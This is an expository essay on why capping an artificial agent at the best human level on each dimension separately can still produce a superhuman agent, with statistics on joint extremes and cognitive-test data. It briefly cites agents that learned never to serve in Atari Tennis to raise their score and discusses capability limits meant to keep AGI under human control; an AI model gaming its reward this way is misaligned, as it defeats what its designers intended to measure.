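# Why matching the best human on every dimension yields a superhuman agent

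## Human limits for artificial agents, and why designers choose the best human

An artificial agent is a computer program that observes a situation, picks an action, observes the result and picks again. Designers sometimes hold such agents to human limits by slowing their reactions to a person's speed, restricting how often they may click, or shrinking their memory. They usually set a separate cap on each measurable quality of behaviour, or dimension, and often base it on the best person on record. Each cap is human in the sense that somebody has reached it. The conjunction problem is that an agent that reaches all the caps at once may still be beyond any human, because the fastest person, the most accurate person and the most tireless person may well be three different people.

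The choice of limit matters most for optimised agents, which are trained to make some score as high as possible. In reinforcement learning, the common form of such training, the agent tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and the training procedure makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Nothing in the procedure represents what the designers wanted the score to measure. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) describes agents that learned never to serve in the Atari game *Tennis*, because random early play lost far more points than it won and doing nothing scored better. Training for a higher score also pushes an agent towards any cap on its abilities. If faster reactions raise the score and the designer forbids reaction times under 150 milliseconds, training will tend to bring the agent to 150 milliseconds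 and keep it there. The agent would then routinely react at a speed that might be a person's best result on a good day.

### Reasons to limit an agent

The most familiar reason to give an artificial agent human limits is fair competition. On 25 November 2025 Elon Musk announced that Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, would take on the best human team at *League of Legends*, a video game in which two teams of five fight in real time. *LoL* by Jack J (2025) reports that the model would watch the monitor through a camera, with no more than 20/20 vision, and would react and click no faster than a human. Lee Sang-hyeok, who plays for the champions T1 under the name Faker, wanted such a rule. According to NOWnews in *LOL電競世紀對決！Faker霸氣喊話：人類的直覺AI是無法完全趕上的*, he said on South Korean television that a match against a machine that dodged every attack in 0.0 seconds would be meaningless, and that judgement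 and positioning should decide the result.

The rule "no faster than human" doesn't specify which human. Sheep Esports, in *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025), took it to mean average human capabilities, while International Business Times, in *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*, took it to mean the speed of a professional player. These are very different handicaps. The limit is undefined until the designer names a reference human, which is the person or percentile the limit is based on.

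Other designers want an agent that people find believable, or at least enjoyable, to deal with. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) note in *Leveling the Playing Field* that overly fast reactions are a common reason an agent's play looks artificial. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, collect examples of deliberate clumsiness. For example, the game programmer Lars Liden advised that computer-controlled enemies should miss with their first shot, so that the player learns where the attack is coming from without taking damage. Google's developers also gave an "uh" to Duplex, an assistant that books appointments by telephone.

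Trazzi and Yampolskiy's main concern, though, is safety. They use the term Artificial Stupidity for deliberately limiting a machine to match human ability at a task, and they want to apply such limits to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Nothing inherent in such a system would keep it at the human level. Without limits, it could come to exceed people in virtually every domain, and people could lose control of it.

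Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2020), in *Artificial Stupidity*, give numbers for some of the limits. For long-term storage, they cite estimates that the brain holds between 10^10 and 10^15 bits, but recommend far less for the machine. They cite Alan Turing's suggestion that 10^7 bits might be enough for a machine to pass as human in conversation, and they consider anything above 10 Gb unsafe because the machine could then store an offline copy of Wikipedia. For short-term memory, they start from the psychologist George Miller's finding that people hold about seven items in mind, give or take two, and suggest giving the machine only two or three pointers to items in its long-term storage.

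One proposed limit on processing speed is an artificial delay. People need up to 100 milliseconds to process a complex image, and they take longer to choose when they have more options. Hick's law gives the time to choose as T = a + bH, where a and b are constants and H is the entropy of the options, a measure of uncertainty in bits. With n equally likely options, H is log₂ n, so the variable part of the delay, bH, is three times as long for eight options (3 bits) as for two (1 bit).

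Trazzi and Yampolskiy aim for a machine no more capable than an average person, but they still set its limits one at a time, using separate lines of research. They recognize some of the problems with this approach. They write that a machine limited to human speed could still reason far better than people, and that a cap on operations per second might not hold it to human level, because the brain did not necessarily evolve to use its operations efficiently. They also concede that a system this constrained might not be generally intelligent. Their proposal is a design sketch and includes no experiments.

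### How many dimensions there are to match

A designer who caps qualities one by one needs a list of them. Canaan and colleagues listed seven, which they call dimensions of fairness, based on three decades of contests between people and game-playing programs.

Input fairness concerns what each side perceives. A person sees a screen and has to scroll or click to learn more, whereas a program may receive a structured list of every object in the game. Output fairness concerns which actions each side can take, and how quickly, forcefully and precisely it can take them. Experience fairness concerns hours of practice, and knowledge fairness concerns access to material that others have compiled, such as books of chess openings. Compute fairness concerns computational power, which is hard to compare because the energy a brain uses on a game is hard to separate from the energy it uses on everything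 else. Psychological fairness covers fear, joy and mental fatigue, which affect only the human side. Common-sense fairness covers background knowledge, such as knowing that dragons are dangerous and coins are worth collecting. In 2019, this kind of knowledge strongly favoured people.

Limits in video games mostly address input and output, and even there they leave gaps. OpenAI's agent for the team game *Dota 2* had a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, in theory comparable to a person's. But it also received the health and attack value of every unit in sight at once, which a human player has to look up by clicking on the units one by one. A person could not react that quickly with complete information about the whole scene. The AI researcher Mike Cook, whose comments Canaan and colleagues report, pointed to moments when the agents interrupted spells and coordinated their abilities in ways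 that seemed impossible for people.

Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest is possible only against an artificial system "essentially equivalent to a flesh and blood human", with a human history of experiences. They intend this as a warning against inferring human-level intelligence from success in a game, but they still think such contests are worth holding. Their conclusion is also useful to designers setting limits, because a system equivalent to a person would combine speed, knowledge and stamina at levels that occur together in people. Separate caps don't specify which combinations occur in people, however many the designer adds.

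### The case for the best human as reference

Once the dimensions are listed, the designer still has to choose which human sets the limit on each one. Choosing the best human lets the agent match anything a person has done on that dimension. A limit at the median would rule out performance that half of all people achieve, making the agent useless as an opponent for professionals and a poor substitute for any expert. No person has exceeded the record, so it is the highest limit a designer can defend as human.

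Records are also easy to find. Toromanoff and colleagues found world records online for 58 of the 61 Atari games they studied. They looked for them because the usual scale overstated how well agents played compared with humans. On that scale, 0% is random play and 100% is the score of one human baseline, which Toromanoff and colleagues describe as a beginner's. The world records have a median of about 4,400%. Rainbow, a leading agent of the time, had a median of about 200%, apparently twice as good as a human, but only 4.2% when the world records defined 100%. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) extends the list of records to all 57 games of the standard benchmark and likewise argues that they represent the human level better than the older baseline.

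Finding the human average on a task takes more work than finding the record, which needs only one well-documented performance. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose comparing AI systems with people on ten cognitive faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning. Their baseline requires a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, all doing the same tasks under the same conditions as the AI systems.

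Caps set at the human record are also easy to check. An inspector can log every reaction time, compare the fastest with the record, and do the same for click rate or memory, without considering how these qualities combine. This is probably the biggest practical attraction of per-dimension limits, but treating each quality separately also causes the conjunction problem.

The human record has a weakness as a standard even on a single dimension. Burnell and colleagues consider requiring a system to reach the sample maximum on every faculty, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. The maximum is one person's score, and it can only stay the same or rise as more people take the test. Their main example of a very strong system therefore scores at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties.

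### The conjunction problem in a small table

Suppose that the human population consists of three people and that a designer cares about three dimensions. All the figures are invented.

| | Reaction time (lower is better) | Accuracy | Hours worked without decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 150 ms | 80% | 4 |
| Ben | 210 ms | 96% | 5 |
| Chloe | 240 ms | 85% | 11 |
| Best on each dimension | 150 ms | 96% | 11 |

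Each row is a profile, which lists a level for every dimension. The bottom row is the composite profile, which takes the best human level from each column. An agent with that profile stays within every cap because it is only as fast to react as Ana, as accurate as Ben and as enduring as Chloe.

People who call such an agent superhuman may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence or argument. One, the absence claim, is that no person has the composite profile. This is true as long as no single person is best, or tied for best, at everything. That condition is met in the table, but whether a real population meets it is an empirical question.

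The dominance claim is that the composite profile equals or beats every person on every listed dimension. This is true by construction, since the best level in a column is at least as good as every other level in it. It holds only if the profile uses the very best level. At the 99th percentile, one person in a hundred still beats the agent on any given dimension, which is why Burnell and colleagues write only that their strong system can match "almost anyone" in the sample. The claim also covers only the listed dimensions, so an agent could dominate Ana, Ben and Chloe in all three columns and still not know that dragons are dangerous.

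The achievement claim, that the agent gets results no person can get, depends on the task as much as on the profile. In the following three cases, the people and the caps are the same. In a game where the player presses a button when a light comes on, only reaction time counts, so the agent ties with Ana. In a job where one target appears each minute for 300 milliseconds, and everyone stops when their performance starts to decline, Ana hits 192 targets (80% of 240), Ben 288, Chloe 561 and the agent about 634, which is 13% more than Chloe. If the targets stay visible for only 200 milliseconds, Ben and Chloe are too slow to hit any. Ana and the agent hit as many as before, so the agent hits more than three times as many as Ana.

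Teamwork doesn't close the gap on the short-lived targets, because Ana can't use Ben's accuracy or Chloe's stamina. Yampolskiy (2021) argues more generally in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* that people can't easily combine all their abilities by transferring them to one another, but a machine could in theory have them all. He expects such a machine to outperform any individual on average over all problems, though perhaps not humanity as a whole.

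How a task combines dimensions therefore matters, and a total score can hide it. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) rate AI systems on ten abilities and add up the results. GPT-5 scored 57% despite a zero for storing new long-term memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that adding scores wrongly treats strength in one ability as compensation for the absence of another. In the target job, nothing compensates for slowness. A composite profile gains most on tasks like that because it has none of the weak spots that hold individuals back. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by what a well-educated adult can do, and expressly not by a "superhuman aggregate" of all such adults' knowledge and skills.

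Two terms from statistics describe what the caps leave out. The marginal distribution of a dimension is how it varies across people, ignoring the other dimensions. For accuracy in the table, it is one person at 80%, one at 85% and one at 96%. The joint distribution is which combinations of values occur across the dimensions, and how often. The table's three columns have three levels each, which could form 27 combinations, but only three occur, one for each person.

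The marginal distributions do not determine the joint distribution. We can rearrange the figures within each column so that Ana has 150 ms, 96% and 11 hours, Ben has 210 ms, 85% and 5 hours, and Chloe has 240 ms, 80% and 4 hours. Each column still contains the same numbers, so every cap stays the same, but Ana now has the composite profile. The dominance claim still holds and the absence claim is false. On any task that depends only on these three dimensions, the agent can do nothing that Ana can't. Only a joint limit, one set on the combination of levels, could differ between the two populations. Whether record-level caps describe a possible person depends on which of the two populations real people resemble more.

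## Probability theory: how rare it is to be extreme in several ways at once

The simplest case is when the dimensions are independent, meaning that a person's level on one gives no information about their level on another. The probabilities then multiply, so the chance of being in the top 1% on four dimensions is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. About 80 of the 8 billion people alive would qualify. The chance of being in the top 0.1% on all four is one in a trillion, which gives an expected 0.008 people, so probably nobody would qualify.

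If the caps are set at the human record, we need the probability that one person holds every record. Dombry, Falk and Zott (2015), in *On functional records and champions*, call such a person the champion of a sample. They calculate the probability that a group has a champion by multiplying the number of members by the chance that one particular member beats everyone else on every dimension. With n members and k independent dimensions, that chance is 1/n^k, so the group has a champion with probability 1/n^(k−1). For 1,000 people and four dimensions, this probability is one in a billion, and it falls further as the group grows.

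### Adding correlation

Human qualities often go together to some degree. The correlation r measures how closely. It is 0 when two dimensions have no linear relationship, 1 when they rise together in a perfectly straight line, and negative when a high level on one tends to come with a low level on the other. The next two sections cover measured correlations. This one uses 0.3 for a modest correlation and 0.6 for a fairly strong one.

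A correlation isn't enough to calculate how many people are extreme on everything. That also takes a model of the joint distribution, and the simplest is a normal model with one common factor. It expresses each level as a number of standard deviations above the average, where the top 1% begins at 2.33. A person's level on dimension i is

X_i = √r · U + √(1 − r) · V_i

U is the same across all of one person's dimensions, while V_i is specific to dimension i. U and the V_i are independent draws from the standard bell curve, and any two dimensions have correlation r. The calculation doesn't require interpreting U as general talent.

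Ivanchenko and Yamnenko (2026), in *Dunnett's and Tukey's procedures under mixed model covariance structures*, use this model for a statistical problem, the comparison of several treatments with one control. They need the chance that every result falls below a limit. Because the bell curve is symmetric, their formula also gives the chance that a person exceeds a threshold t on all k dimensions:

P = ∫ φ(u) · [Φ((√r · u − t) / √(1 − r))]^k du

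Here φ(u) is the height of the bell curve at u, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal population below x. The bracketed term is the chance that someone whose common factor is u exceeds t on one dimension. Once u is fixed, the dimensions are independent, so raising this term to the power k gives the chance of exceeding t on all k dimensions. The integral averages that chance over the population, weighting each u by how common it is.

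If r = 0.3, somebody with an average common factor (u = 0) has a 0.27% chance of being in the top 1% on any one dimension, and about one chance in 18 billion of being there on all four. For somebody with u = 3, the chances are 21% on one dimension and about one in 540 on all four. People with a common factor around that high are rare, but they make up nearly all of those who reach the top 1% on all four. Evaluating the integral for several values of k and r gives the following frequencies.

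| Dimensions on which a person is in the top 1% | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 530 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 68,000 | 1 in 2,800 |
| 8 | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 1 in 3.8 million | 1 in 13,000 |

Even a modest correlation makes such people much more common. At r = 0.3, nearly 120,000 people alive would be in the top 1% on all four dimensions, and about 2,000 on all eight. An agent capped at the 99th percentile would therefore still have some human peers, though very few as a share of the population.

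Fewer people reach all four caps when the caps are higher. At r = 0.3, about one person in 11 million is in the top 0.1% on all four dimensions, or some 700 people worldwide. If one person in a million reaches each cap, the expected number who reach all four is 0.0002 at r = 0.3 and about two at r = 0.6. If only one person in 8 billion reaches each cap, which is roughly world-record level, the chance that anyone alive reaches all four is about one in 250,000, even at r = 0.6. These last figures depend on the far tail of the model, where there is hardly any data to check it.

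Extra dimensions also rule out fewer people when the dimensions are correlated. *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex* (2020) gives bounds on the chance of being above average on all n equally correlated dimensions. When the correlation r is above 0.5, that chance falls roughly in proportion to n^(1−1/r). At r = 0.6, going from ten dimensions to a hundred cuts it by a factor of about five. If the dimensions were independent, each added dimension would halve it.

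In *The number of exceptional people*, Gignac (2025) simulated 20 million people with three normally distributed traits: intelligence, conscientiousness and emotional stability. He took the correlations from published meta-analyses. Conscientiousness and emotional stability had a correlation of 0.42, and the other two correlations were close to zero. About 16% of the simulated people were at or above average on all three traits, 0.94% were at least one standard deviation above average on all three, and 85 per million were at least two. Only one person in the 20 million was at least three standard deviations above average on all three. If the traits had been independent, about 12 per million would have reached two standard deviations, so one sizeable correlation out of three raised the figure about sevenfold.

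### Regression to the mean

People who are extreme on one dimension are usually less extreme on another, which is called regression to the mean. Under the normal model, someone x standard deviations above average on one dimension is expected to be r·x standard deviations above average on the other, where r is the correlation between the two. If reaction speed and accuracy have a correlation of 0.3, a person 4 standard deviations above average on speed is expected to be only 1.2 above average on accuracy.

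That is an average, and individuals vary around it with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), or 0.95 here. To be 4 standard deviations above the mean on accuracy too, our fast reactor has to exceed that average by 2.8. This happens in about one case in 600, compared with about one in 32,000 in the whole population. Extremely fast people are therefore about fifty times as likely to be extremely accurate, though few of them are.

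The same thing happens at the low end. *Composite score extremity effect*, an explainer hosted by the University of British Columbia, gives the example of a person who scores 70 on one of two similar tests, each with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The person's predicted score on the other test might be 78, which is 8 points closer to the average and corresponds to a correlation of about 0.73.

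The composite profile leaves this regression out. It keeps Ana's speed but not her accuracy, which is probably much closer to the average.

### What happens to the link between dimensions at the extremes

Regression to the mean concerns a person's expected level. For agents capped at records, it matters more whether the people at the very top of one dimension are also at the very top of another, which is called upper tail dependence. Of the people above a given percentile on the first dimension, some share are also above the same percentile on the second. The coefficient of upper tail dependence is the limit of that share as the percentile approaches 100.

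Under the normal model the limit is zero for every correlation below 1, and statisticians call such dimensions asymptotically independent. De Carvalho and Ramos credit the zero limit to Sibuya's *Bivariate extreme statistics, I* (1960) in their review *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, II* (2012). Mardia (1964) points out that Watson had already obtained the condition for normal distributions in 1954. The one-factor formula with k = 2 shows how fast the share falls.

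| People at this level on one dimension | Share also there on the other, r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 1% | 5.6% | 19% |
| Top 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 9.5% |
| Top one in a million | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 1.4% |

The term "asymptotically independent" is easy to misread, because dimensions it describes can still be dependent at any finite level. At r = 0.3, people in the top 1% on one dimension are 5.6 times as likely to be in the top 1% on the other as they would be if the dimensions were independent. At the one-in-a-million level, they are about 300 times as likely. The share of people at the top of one dimension who are also at the top of the other goes to zero as the cutoff rises, but more slowly than under independence, so the ratio between the two cases grows. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* makes the same point: zero tail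 dependence doesn't mean that the normal model turns into the independent one at the extremes. *Nonparametric estimation of extremal dependence* (2014) cautions that the limit can't be used to quantify the dependence left above a high but finite threshold, and human records are finite thresholds.

If a share s of people exceed the threshold on each of two dimensions with correlation r, the share who exceed it on both shrinks roughly as s raised to the power 2/(1 + r), according to *Tail dependence of the Gaussian copula revisited* (2016). The power is 2 for independent dimensions, 1.54 at r = 0.3 and 1.25 at r = 0.6.

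The most useful result supporting the claim that nobody has the composite profile comes from Balkema and Nolde (2009). In *Asymptotic independence for unimodal densities*, they prove that as a sample grows, the probability that one point has the maximum on both dimensions goes to zero if and only if the dimensions are asymptotically independent. Under the normal model, speed and accuracy are asymptotically independent even if they are strongly correlated, so in a large enough population the fastest person and the most accurate person are almost certainly different people.

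Whether real extremes behave this way depends on what causes them. Balkema and Nolde give the example of the highest water levels recorded at three ports over 200 years. They would expect the five worst years at IJmuiden in the Netherlands to overlap considerably with the five worst at Harwich in England, because the same North Atlantic storms flood both. Different storms hit New Orleans, so its worst years should be different. Similarly, if a rare shared cause raised several human abilities to extraordinary levels, the same people could hold several of the records.

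The Student t distribution can represent this kind of clustering. It resembles the normal distribution but has heavier tails, and it effectively multiplies all of one person's levels by the same random factor, so anyone with a large factor can be extreme in several ways. Lecture notes from TU Graz (2020) give its tail dependence as

λ = 2 · T(√(ν + 1) · √((1 − r)/(1 + r)))

where ν, the degrees of freedom, is lower for heavier tails, and T(x) is the chance that a t variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom exceeds x. With ν = 4 and r = 0.3, λ is about 16%. However high the threshold, then, about one in six of the people above it on one dimension would also be above it on the other. Even with a correlation of zero, λ would be about 8%.

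### The total score of an agent at the same level on everything

The calculations so far count the people who match an agent on every dimension. Many tasks don't require matching it on all of them, because strength on one dimension can make up for weakness on another. The simplest model of such a task adds up the levels on k equally weighted dimensions.

Suppose the agent is at level t on each of them, so that its sum is kt. Among people the sum averages zero. Its variance, the square of its standard deviation, is k + k(k − 1)r: each dimension contributes 1, and each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs contributes r. Dividing the agent's sum by the standard deviation gives its total score in standard deviations:

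z = t · √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

For an agent at the 99th percentile on four dimensions with r = 0.3, t is 2.33, the square root is 1.45 and z is about 3.4. About one person in 2,700 has a total as high as the agent's. If the dimensions are independent, the square root is 2, z is about 4.65 and the figure is one in 600,000. The agent is at the same level on every dimension in both cases, but its total is rarer in the second because people's strengths coincide less often.

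*Why is my composite score so low*, a Riverside Insights support page, discusses a person who scores 70 on each of two visual tests in the Woodcock-Johnson battery. The combined score is about 65, because few people do that badly on both tests. The formula gives 65 if the two tests have a correlation of about 0.47. Similarly, an agent that scores 130 on several tests has an overall score above 130, because few people do that well on all of them.

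An agent at the 99th percentile on all four dimensions has a total score well within the human range. If the dimensions correlate at r = 0.3, about 3 million people alive would equal or beat that total, but only about one in 25 of them would match the agent on every dimension. The others are weaker than the agent on at least one dimension and make up for it elsewhere.

The conclusion is different at the human record. Under the normal model the total score is normally distributed, so the best total among 8 billion people is roughly 6.3 standard deviations above average, about the same as the best level on any single dimension. The composite profile is about 6.3 standard deviations above average on every dimension, and with four dimensions its total is 9.2 standard deviations above average at r = 0.3 and still about 7.6 at r = 0.6. The ratio between the composite's total and the best human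 total is the square root in the formula, and the size of the population hardly affects it.

Hua and Joe (2012), in *Intermediate Tail Dependence*, use the same square root to calculate how quickly joint extremes become rare in more than two dimensions. In the normal case, the share of people above a threshold t on all k dimensions shrinks roughly as the single-dimension share raised to the power k/(1 + (k − 1)r), which is the square of our factor. This is because, in a plot with one axis per dimension, the most likely way to exceed t on every dimension is to be barely above t on each. That point is t√(k/(1 + (k − 1)r)) standard deviations from the centre.

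As dimensions are added, the agent's total grows without limit only if they are independent. If they are correlated, the factor approaches 1/√r as k grows, which is 1.83 at r = 0.3. An agent at the 99th percentile on an unlimited number of such dimensions would have a total of about 4.2, a level that one person in 92,000 reaches.

### Where the argument weakens

If r is close to 1, being extreme on every dimension is hardly rarer than being extreme on one. The factor approaches 1 and the agent's total approaches t, so an agent in the top 1% on each dimension is in about the top 1% overall. This happens when a designer lists four measures of what is really one skill. Negative correlations make the agent's total more extreme. If four dimensions trade off against each other with r = −0.1, the factor is 2.4, higher than for independent dimensions.

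A more serious problem is that correlations don't determine how often extremes coincide. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes how to build two variables with a chosen correlation by copying the first variable with some probability and otherwise drawing the second independently. In a four-dimensional version, 30% of people have the same level on every dimension, and the other 70% have independent levels. Each dimension is still normal, every pair still has a correlation of 0.3, and a person 4 standard deviations above average on one dimension is still expected to be 1.2 above average on another. But about one person in 330 is now in the top 1% on all four dimensions, instead of one in 68,000. The chance that a single person holds all four records is about 10%, however large the population.

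Nobody thinks people are like that, and *Quantitative Methods in Finance* calls the construction unappealing. But the construction shows that a table of correlations can't establish the absence claim by itself. De Carvalho and Ramos note that pairs of variables generally give little information about how often three are high together, so checking every pair of dimensions for joint extremes isn't enough either. Establishing the claim requires counting the people who are high on every dimension.

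The number of people in the top 1% on every dimension doesn't depend on the shape of each dimension's distribution. Human reaction times, for example, aren't normally distributed, but measuring them on a different scale doesn't change who is in the top 1%. Balkema and Nolde note that any rescaling that preserves the order also preserves asymptotic independence. The joint-exceedance table therefore relies on the normal model only for the pattern of dependence. Total scores are more sensitive to the choice of scale, since stretching the top of a scale changes how much an extreme level adds to the sum.

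The total also depends on the weights. *Composite Scores*, a chapter of the textbook *Individual Psychometrics*, defines a composite as a sum that may be weighted. If one of four dimensions counts for 70% of the total and the others for 10% each, then at r = 0.3 the agent at the 99th percentile has a total of about 2.9, and one person in 465 matches it, compared with one in 2,700 under equal weights.

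Finally, many tasks don't add strengths up. For the same agent, at the 99th percentile on four dimensions with r = 0.3, about one person in 27 is as good if only a person's best quality counts, as in a team where everyone specialises. If the levels add up, one person in 2,700 is as good. If the weakest quality decides the result, as it nearly does for the short-lived targets that Ben and Chloe were too slow to hit, the figure is one in 68,000.

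## Cognitive tests: how often one person scores high on everything

Neuropsychologists count how many high scores healthy people get so that they can detect decline in very able patients. Such a patient's memory or attention may be declining even though they still score at the average on every test, so the first sign of trouble can be that the expected high scores are missing. These counts show part of the joint distribution of scores without relying on a model.

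Iverson and Karr (2021), in *Improving the Methodology for Identifying Mild Cognitive Impairment in Intellectually High-Functioning Adults*, made such a count for the NIH Toolbox Cognition Battery, a 30-minute set of seven tests from the US National Institutes of Health. From a sample recruited to represent the US population, they included the 730 adults aged 18 to 85 who reported no developmental, psychiatric, substance use or neurological disorder.

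Five of the tests measure fluid abilities, which depend relatively little on acquired knowledge. They cover working memory, memory for a sequence of pictures, speed at comparing patterns, resistance to distraction, and switching between rules. The other two test vocabulary and reading aloud. They give a crystallized score, which reflects acquired knowledge and serves as the study's estimate of intelligence. The table shows the percentage of the 730 people who had at least a given number of fluid scores that were high for their age.

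| Cut-off for a high score | 1 or more | 2 or more | 3 or more | 4 or more | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 90.7 | 73.3 | 53.8 | 33.6 | 11.9 |
| 63rd | 79.0 | 56.4 | 36.4 | 16.2 | 5.9 |
| 75th | 66.3 | 38.8 | 19.3 | 7.4 | 2.2 |
| 84th | 48.6 | 21.9 | 8.4 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| 91st | 32.7 | 10.3 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 95th | 23.0 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 98th | 10.1 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

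Almost half of these people are in the top 16% on at least one of the five tests, but only 12% are at or above average on all five. One person out of 730 reached the 91st percentile on every test, and nobody reached the 95th on all of them.

Multiple high scores are more common among people with more education or higher intelligence. Among people with 12 years of education, 20.0% scored at or above the 84th percentile on two or more tests, compared with 27.1% of those with 16 or more years and 45.2% of those with a crystallized score of at least 120 (roughly the top 9%). Only three people reached the 84th percentile on all five tests, and all three had at least 16 years of education and a crystallized score of 110 or more. Yet 19% of the 73 people with a crystallized score of at least 120 had at least one fluid score in the bottom 16%.

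### Comparison with independence

In this sample, about 16.4% of all fluid scores reach the 84th percentile and 6.0% reach the 95th. From those rates, we can calculate the percentage of people who would have several high scores if the tests were independent, or if every pair had a correlation of 0.3 under the one-factor normal model. Both calculations assume that high scores are equally common on all five tests.

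| High scores | 84th: observed | Independent | r = 0.3 | 95th: observed | Independent | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 48.6 | 59.3 | 49.1 | 23.0 | 26.6 | 22.5 |
| 2 or more | 21.9 | 19.2 | 21.6 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| 3 or more | 8.4 | 3.4 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 4 or more | 2.9 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.006 | 0.3 |
| All 5 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 | under 0.001 | 0.04 |

The scores are clearly not independent. High scores cluster in the same people, so more people have no high scores than independence predicts, and far more have four or five. The number with four or more is about nine times the prediction. The number with two or more is a poor test of independence, because with a cutoff at the 84th percentile it is close to what independence predicts.

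The model with a correlation of 0.3 matches every observed figure to within about half a percentage point. This is reasonably good evidence for using the model up to the 95th percentile, but not at the level of human records. A sample of 730 people is unlikely to include even one who is in the top 1% on four dimensions.

Duff, Presley and colleagues (2025), in *Both sides of the bell curve*, counted the high scores of 165 older adults on a battery of 12 subtests, with the cut-off at the 75th percentile. Participants averaged three high scores each. If the subtests were independent, that rate would give 97% of people at least one high score, but only 86% had at least one. Nobody had more than ten. The sample exaggerates how much high scores cluster in the same people, because 97 of the participants had mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease, which lowers many scores at once.

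### Do abilities separate at the top?

The clustering reflects one of the most robust findings in psychology. People who do well on practically any mental test, from memorising digits to finding synonyms, are likely to do well on the rest (Kovacs and Conway, 2019). Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and summarise what the tests share as a general factor, g. A test's loading on g measures how closely its scores follow that factor.

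Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, analysed data on 17,979 US children who took tests up to seven times between kindergarten and fifth grade. The tests' loadings on g ranged from 0.44 to 0.89. The product of two tests' loadings is roughly the correlation that g produces between them, which in fifth grade is about 0.70 for mathematics and reading but only 0.28 for a card-sorting task and working memory. Capping mathematics and reading separately therefore creates much less of a conjunction problem than capping card sorting and working memory separately.

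Correlations in the whole population may overstate how often the same person scores best on different tests. In 1927 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that mental tests correlate less strongly among people of high ability, which he called the law of diminishing returns. If the correlations keep weakening up to the highest levels of ability, the record holders on different tests are even less likely to be the same person than those population-wide figures suggest.

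Most of the evidence suggests that correlations between cognitive tests weaken somewhat as ability rises. Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, combined 408 studies published over a century and found this decline in the average correlation. A systematic review, *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022), covered 51 methodologically sound studies with 264,300 participants and mostly supported the law too. So did Tucker-Drob (2009), with a nationally representative US sample aged 4 to 101, and *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (2025), with 4,129 people who took the Wechsler intelligence tests in Germany.

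*Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* (Sorjonen, Madison and Melin, 2021) cites a study that split 10,535 Irish schoolchildren by their verbal reasoning scores. A single component accounted for 43.6% of the variance in seven other tests among the low scorers and 36.2% among the high scorers. If all seven tests are equally correlated, those percentages correspond to correlations of about 0.34 and 0.26. Under the one-factor model, one person in 39,000 is in the top 1% on four dimensions if the correlation is 0.34, and one in 125,000 if it is 0.26. At either correlation, such people are far more common than they would be if the dimensions were independent.

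The weakening could also be partly an artefact of test difficulty. Fogarty and Stankov (1995), in *Challenging the "Law of Diminishing Returns"*, point out that ordinary intelligence tests separate very able people poorly. Scores that bunch near the maximum can't correlate strongly. They gave 15-year-old boys harder tasks, including pairs of tests done at the same time, and found that the scores had more in common among the high-ability boys than among the others. With easy tests of perceptual speed, the two groups showed the same correlations. These comparisons involved only 20 to 29 people per group, so they are weak evidence against hundreds of studies, but the objection about test difficulty applies to many of those studies.

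Disturbances such as illness, low motivation or confusion about the language can also produce Spearman's pattern. *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance* (Sorjonen and Melin, 2020) reproduced the pattern in a simulation by adding a disturbance that varied in size between people. Somebody who is ill on the day probably does badly on every test, which makes the tests look more closely related among low scorers.

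Stricter statistical checks haven't settled the matter. One is whether the distribution of g has a longer tail at the low end, and another is whether test scores stray further from g among more able people. Sorjonen and colleagues applied both to 2,469 subsamples of data on intelligence tests, reaction times, Olympic decathlons and incomes. Properties that helped a subsample pass one check made it likely to fail the other, and only about 1.3% of subsamples, weighted by size, passed both. The researchers suggest this is one reason newer methods often fail to find clear evidence for the law, but they leave open whether it is an artefact.

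The results for children are also mixed. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, studied a large sample of British twins tested at 7, 9 and 10. The common component was stronger in the low-ability half at every age, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. Bardach and colleagues found that the common component weakened in 26 of 34 estimates, generally by a small amount.

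Correlations between tests seem likely to weaken somewhat as ability rises over the ordinary range. It is less clear whether they keep weakening to the top, because these studies mostly compare broad ability groups, which include few people near a record.

### Memory champions

Competitive memorisers do approach and even break records. *Super-Memorizers Are Not Super-Recognizers* describes one who learned 215 names and matched them to faces in 15 minutes at a competition in Istanbul in 2015. Another held the world record in four of the 17 official memory disciplines, more than anyone else. So nobody held all 17 records, even though all the disciplines involve memorising.

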